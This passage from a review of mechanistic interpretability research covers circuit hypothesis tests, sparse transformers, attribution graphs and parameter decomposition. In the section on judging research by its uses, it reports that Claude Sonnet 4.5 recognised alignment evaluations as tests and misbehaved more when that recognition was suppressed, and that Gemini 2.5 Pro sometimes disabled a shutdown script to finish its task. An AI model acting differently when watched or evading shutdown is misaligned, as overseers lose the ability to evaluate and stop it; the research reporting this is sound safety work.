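Zhang and colleagues call reproducing the model's mistakes a necessary but not sufficient test. A full explanation of the model's behaviour must pass it. A more modest claim, that GPT-2 small normally follows the three steps but other influences occasionally override them, could be true even if the circuit fails the test. The 15.2% is therefore stronger evidence against the circuit as a complete account than against the three steps.

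### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual expectations about circuits into three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
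- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from programs, so their algorithms were known. The other four were for induction, naming the next argument in a description of a Python function, choosing a later year, and the John-and-Mary task.

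| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python arguments | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| John and Mary | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the John-and-Mary circuit and about 50% of those in the later-year circuit without making them less faithful. But both circuits were still more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so they clearly included connections that matter for the tasks.

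Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems, because it means only that the test found no significant problem, which is more likely with a small sample. With a large enough sample, almost any circuit in a trained model would probably fail the independence test, because the test would detect even a trace of leftover information. The induction and Python circuits come from very small transformers, while the two circuits that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. The results may therefore reflect model size more than which behaviours have clean circuits.

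### What would refute the search for building blocks

The induction head shows that building blocks exist, since one good example is enough. The claim that a limited set of them explains much of what models do could still turn out to be false.

That claim would fail if knowing what a part does in one task didn't help predict its effect in others. Researchers could test this by writing down a head's function, predicting what a swap should do in a new task, and comparing the result with predictions for randomly chosen heads. The claim would also fail if every new task required as many new building blocks as the one before, because the known ones would save no work.

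Untidy neurons are not enough to refute the claim, because a building block can consist of many neurons, as the angle-doubling block does. A circuit that changes with the wording of the prompt is not enough either, as long as its parts keep their functions in the new arrangement.

### What would refute the search for specific circuits

The search for specific circuits assumes that, for a given behaviour, a small set of parts and a short account of their steps can predict what the model does on new prompts. A stronger version of this assumption is that they can also predict the model's mistakes. Researchers need to specify the behaviour, the circuit's maximum size and the required accuracy in advance. Otherwise they can make any circuit appear to pass by dropping the prompts it fails on or adding connections.

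The search would fail for that behaviour if new wordings kept requiring new circuits that don't work on each other's prompts. It would also fail if the account needed so many parts and exceptions to match the model that it became nearly as long as a table of answers, or if the proposed steps did no better on the swapping test in the trained model than in one with random weights.

Several valid circuits for one behaviour may carry out the same steps, so finding them does not refute the idea that the behaviour has a clean algorithm. Finding that a circuit shares its parts with other tasks does not refute it either, because the way those parts connect may be specific to the behaviour. A single failed circuit is weak evidence against the search for clean algorithms, since a better circuit may exist. The evidence would be strong only if different search methods and units of analysis kept failing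 on many behaviours.

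## How research programmes have responded

Researchers disagree about whether to keep searching for complete explanations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists how to divide a network into parts as one of the field's unsolved problems. The more than two dozen researchers who wrote it now take different approaches. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up on full reverse-engineering, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson at Anthropic trace the computation behind single prompts, and Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey, now at the company Goodfire, split the weights themselves into parts.

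### Whether a full explanation is realistic

In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott published an essay called *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability*. They argue that a large model is a complex system, with too many interacting parts for its behaviour to have a short description, and that researchers should study such systems from the top down. If they are right, we should expect to find bags of heuristics and shifting circuits.

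A Stanford essay, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers a different complaint, that the field has produced nothing useful. Its examples include a 2013 method for explaining image classifiers, which led to a record-setting classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer. These benefits came from partial understanding, so they don't show that a full explanation is possible.

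An older argument concerns how much of a model's performance researchers would have to explain. Suppose a crude model based only on word frequencies has a prediction error of 10, an older language model has an error of 2.2, and a newer one has an error of 2.0. An explanation that recovers 97.5% of the newer model's improvement over the crude one has an error of 2.2, so it may cover only what the older model could already do. In a 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 would need to recover about 98% of its performance just to match GPT-3.5.

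Another participant, who had supervised the work on copy suppression, thought such figures were out of reach because models are probably "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interact in complicated ways. The copy suppression account is one of the best explanations of a single head, yet its stricter version recovered only 30–40% of the head's effect. This participant replied that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few cases where GPT-4 succeeds and GPT-3.5 fails. That is plausible, but an average score can't show whether an explanation covers those cases.

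### Judging research by its uses

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind formally adopted the less ambitious goal in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it says that progress toward full reverse-engineering has been disappointing and lists several obstacles. One is self-repair, "meaning that we can't get clean info from causal interventions". The others have less to do with untidy circuits. Sparse autoencoders leave persistent errors, models increasingly use long chains of written reasoning and outside tools, and models designed to be interpretable cost too much to compete with the best ones.

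The team also believes that models have some readable structure plus a long tail of "increasingly messy and arcane heuristics", and it is willing to leave the tail unexplained. But it says this belief isn't essential to the decision, and mainly argues that the new approach seems more likely to make advanced AI safe. Nanda gave this messiness more weight in an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, where he saw no realistic path to robust guarantees because of "all kinds of complexities and messiness".

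Under the pragmatic approach, researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a safety problem and try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind's leading example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represents this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the direction might also represent concepts related to misbehaviour, which would inflate the 8%, but doubts that this happened.

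In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt made it clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

The programme has therefore delivered useful results, but the Gemini case did not involve examining the model's internals. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that need fewer resources on every task, only work that scores well will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. Google DeepMind accepts part of this objection, since it says its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely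 foreseeable".

### Training models to have small circuits

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, makes the opposite case in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as a personal view. He compares understanding a model to using a debugger to see what a program does at each step, instead of guessing from printed messages. He also expects future AI to differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons could fail without warning.

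Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible, but he thinks researchers can measure their progress towards it. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so for now they have to use weaker ones, and progress means doing well on increasingly strict tests. His main evidence that progress is possible comes from models that OpenAI trained to have simple circuits.

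In ordinary models, each neuron connects to the whole residual stream, so a computation can spread over many parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made this harder by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They trained small transformers on Python code and kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

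They then tested 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other part of the model was held at its average value over the training text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with the same overall skill. The quotation mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

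Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. In an invented example, the threshold is 0.3:

| List | Open brackets | Tokens so far | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, short | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | One bracket (right) |
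| Nested, short | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | Two brackets (right) |
| Nested, long | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One bracket (wrong) |

The circuit implied that long nested lists would cause the model to make mistakes, and they did. They also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting mistakes is a more impressive test than matching correct answers, and the John-and-Mary circuit largely fails to reproduce GPT-2 small's mistakes. The account is still simplified, because it leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that also belong to the circuit.

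Gao contrasts these results with the far larger John-and-Mary circuit. He admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because GPT-2 small wasn't trained to be easy to explain.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. They suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and looking for patterns that recur in ordinary models. They also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. In results they call preliminary, they changed a sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write the other mark.

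### Testing sparse models one weight at a time

Finding a small circuit for a chosen task doesn't show that the rest of the model is readable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, sampled nonzero weights from the MLP blocks without choosing a task first. They set each one to zero, found the text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write short programs describing when the weight matters.

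To test a program, they restored the weight only where the program said it mattered. This had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The program also had to single out no more than half of the text. The table shows how many weights passed on the text used to write the program, and how many passed reliably on new text:

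| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (ordinary) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two story models, which have the same architecture. The sparse one did about six times as well as the other. But in every model, at least 85% of the nonzero weights lacked a reliable description. Even a program that passes describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

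OpenAI's approach has produced small circuits for simple tasks, with some independent support, but it hasn't been scaled to large models. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still described it as needing much more compute than normal training and as hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Wu and colleagues also found that models trained this way didn't use one circuit for all wordings of a task.

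A reply to Gao's essay argues that a researcher can't be sure of any answer about a model without ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that would make the answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped that good informal arguments could replace proofs, but came to think that self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make even informal arguments hard to produce.

### Explaining one prompt at a time

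Anthropic's attribution graphs apply to large working models. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and the two pathways for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku came from it. The researchers replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features that can each write to several layers, and they hold the attention weights fixed at their values for the prompt. The influence of one feature on a later one is then a simple product:

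influence = activation of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 to a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 2 to the "Austin" feature's input. The graph shows the most important of these contributions, from the prompt to the answer.

Researchers study single prompts partly for a practical reason, which would apply even if circuits didn't change with the wording. The connection weights could in principle give one map for all prompts, but Gao and colleagues explain that these weights are too noisy and that a clean picture requires a specific prompt. On any one prompt most features are inactive, so most of the irrelevant connections drop out.

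The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a graph doesn't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Later work traces attention to pairs of features, but the work is usually distributed across several heads, so the result is seldom a simple circuit.

An attribution graph records how strongly one feature influenced another, but not the full rule that connects them. Nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone, so it is also not an algorithm. The approach has still worked as a tool for exploration. Google DeepMind credits cross-layer transcoders with revealing that models plan ahead, and recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool wherever the transcoders already exist. Gao's assessment that the approach gives up some rigour to work on the largest models seems fair.

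### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is the most direct response to distributed mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons, heads and layers often don't correspond to single computations. They also object that transcoders replace the model's own machinery with a different kind, and so may find structure that the model doesn't have.

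Their method writes each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input x and writes one direction, u. If the input's component along v (the product v·x) is 3, the piece adds 3u to the output. A second network learns which pieces matter for each token.

Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly, must not change the output much. During training, an opposing search looks for the combination whose removal changes the output most. Without this rule, the method could create a separate piece for every training text, which would reproduce every output but amount to a lookup table.

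Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found about 10,000 active pieces, of which around 205 matter for a typical token. In the attention layer they examined most closely, every query and key piece spanned more than one head. For instance, one query piece responds to some forms of "to be" and works with a key piece that responds to "it". Someone studying one head at a time would see only fragments of this. At least in this small model, some of the apparent disorder comes from using heads as the unit of analysis.

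The decomposition is still rough. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after a tenth of its training. The decomposition also has only limited resistance to damaging combinations. On a standard scale where 0 means identical, the difference from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of the opposing search to 40 after 320 steps.

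A circuit's apparent simplicity also depends on how strict the test is. For the prompt "< u , v", 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing ">" when the researchers kept the other pieces off. The same 14 failed completely when the opposing search chose which others to switch on. A circuit found under the stricter test had 162 pieces, though for the slightly shorter prompt "< u".

Understanding a piece should also make it possible to edit the model. The researchers changed one piece's output so that the model would complete text emoticons as a surprised face, ":o". This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same with fewer side effects. They had also picked a task that seemed to have its own pieces, so the edit shows that the approach can work but isn't a typical case.

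Earlier versions of the method dealt mainly with toy networks, so decomposing a whole language model is real progress. The larger goal is to combine explanations of single texts into an account of the entire model, but Bushnaq and colleagues don't yet know whether their pieces are robust enough for that. Goodfire says in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that it can build frontier AI systems that people understand, but the decomposed model has 67 million parameters, far fewer than frontier models. A later method, in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), keeps the same kind of piece but ties it to features in the model's activations, with the aim of handling larger models.

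### Starting from candidate algorithms

Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think researchers should start with a clear hypothesis. They complain that most studies explore low-level circuits without one, and that the findings remain fragmented. They blame the field's priorities, especially its focus on making models larger, rather than the messiness of the models.

Researchers would start with tasks that have several known algorithms, such as finding a route through connected rooms. Suppose room A leads to B and C, and B leads to D. A breadth-first search considers both B and C before D, while a depth-first search follows B to D before it considers C. The two searches may return the same route, but they consider the rooms in different orders, which researchers can look for in a model's activations. The model may also use neither algorithm and rely on compressed solutions from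 its training.

Eberle and colleagues want to build a shared library of the basic operations found this way, along with simple tasks that require each one and the mechanisms that carry it out. Their first examples include copy suppression and the detection of repeated words. Researchers would then study how the operations combine, and would use ablations to check what each contributes, although self-repair makes this check less reliable.

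Eberle and colleagues are searching for basic operations that they hope different models share. The neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses for both plain sums and calendar questions are a good candidate, but Llama and Gemma differ in how they encode numbers.
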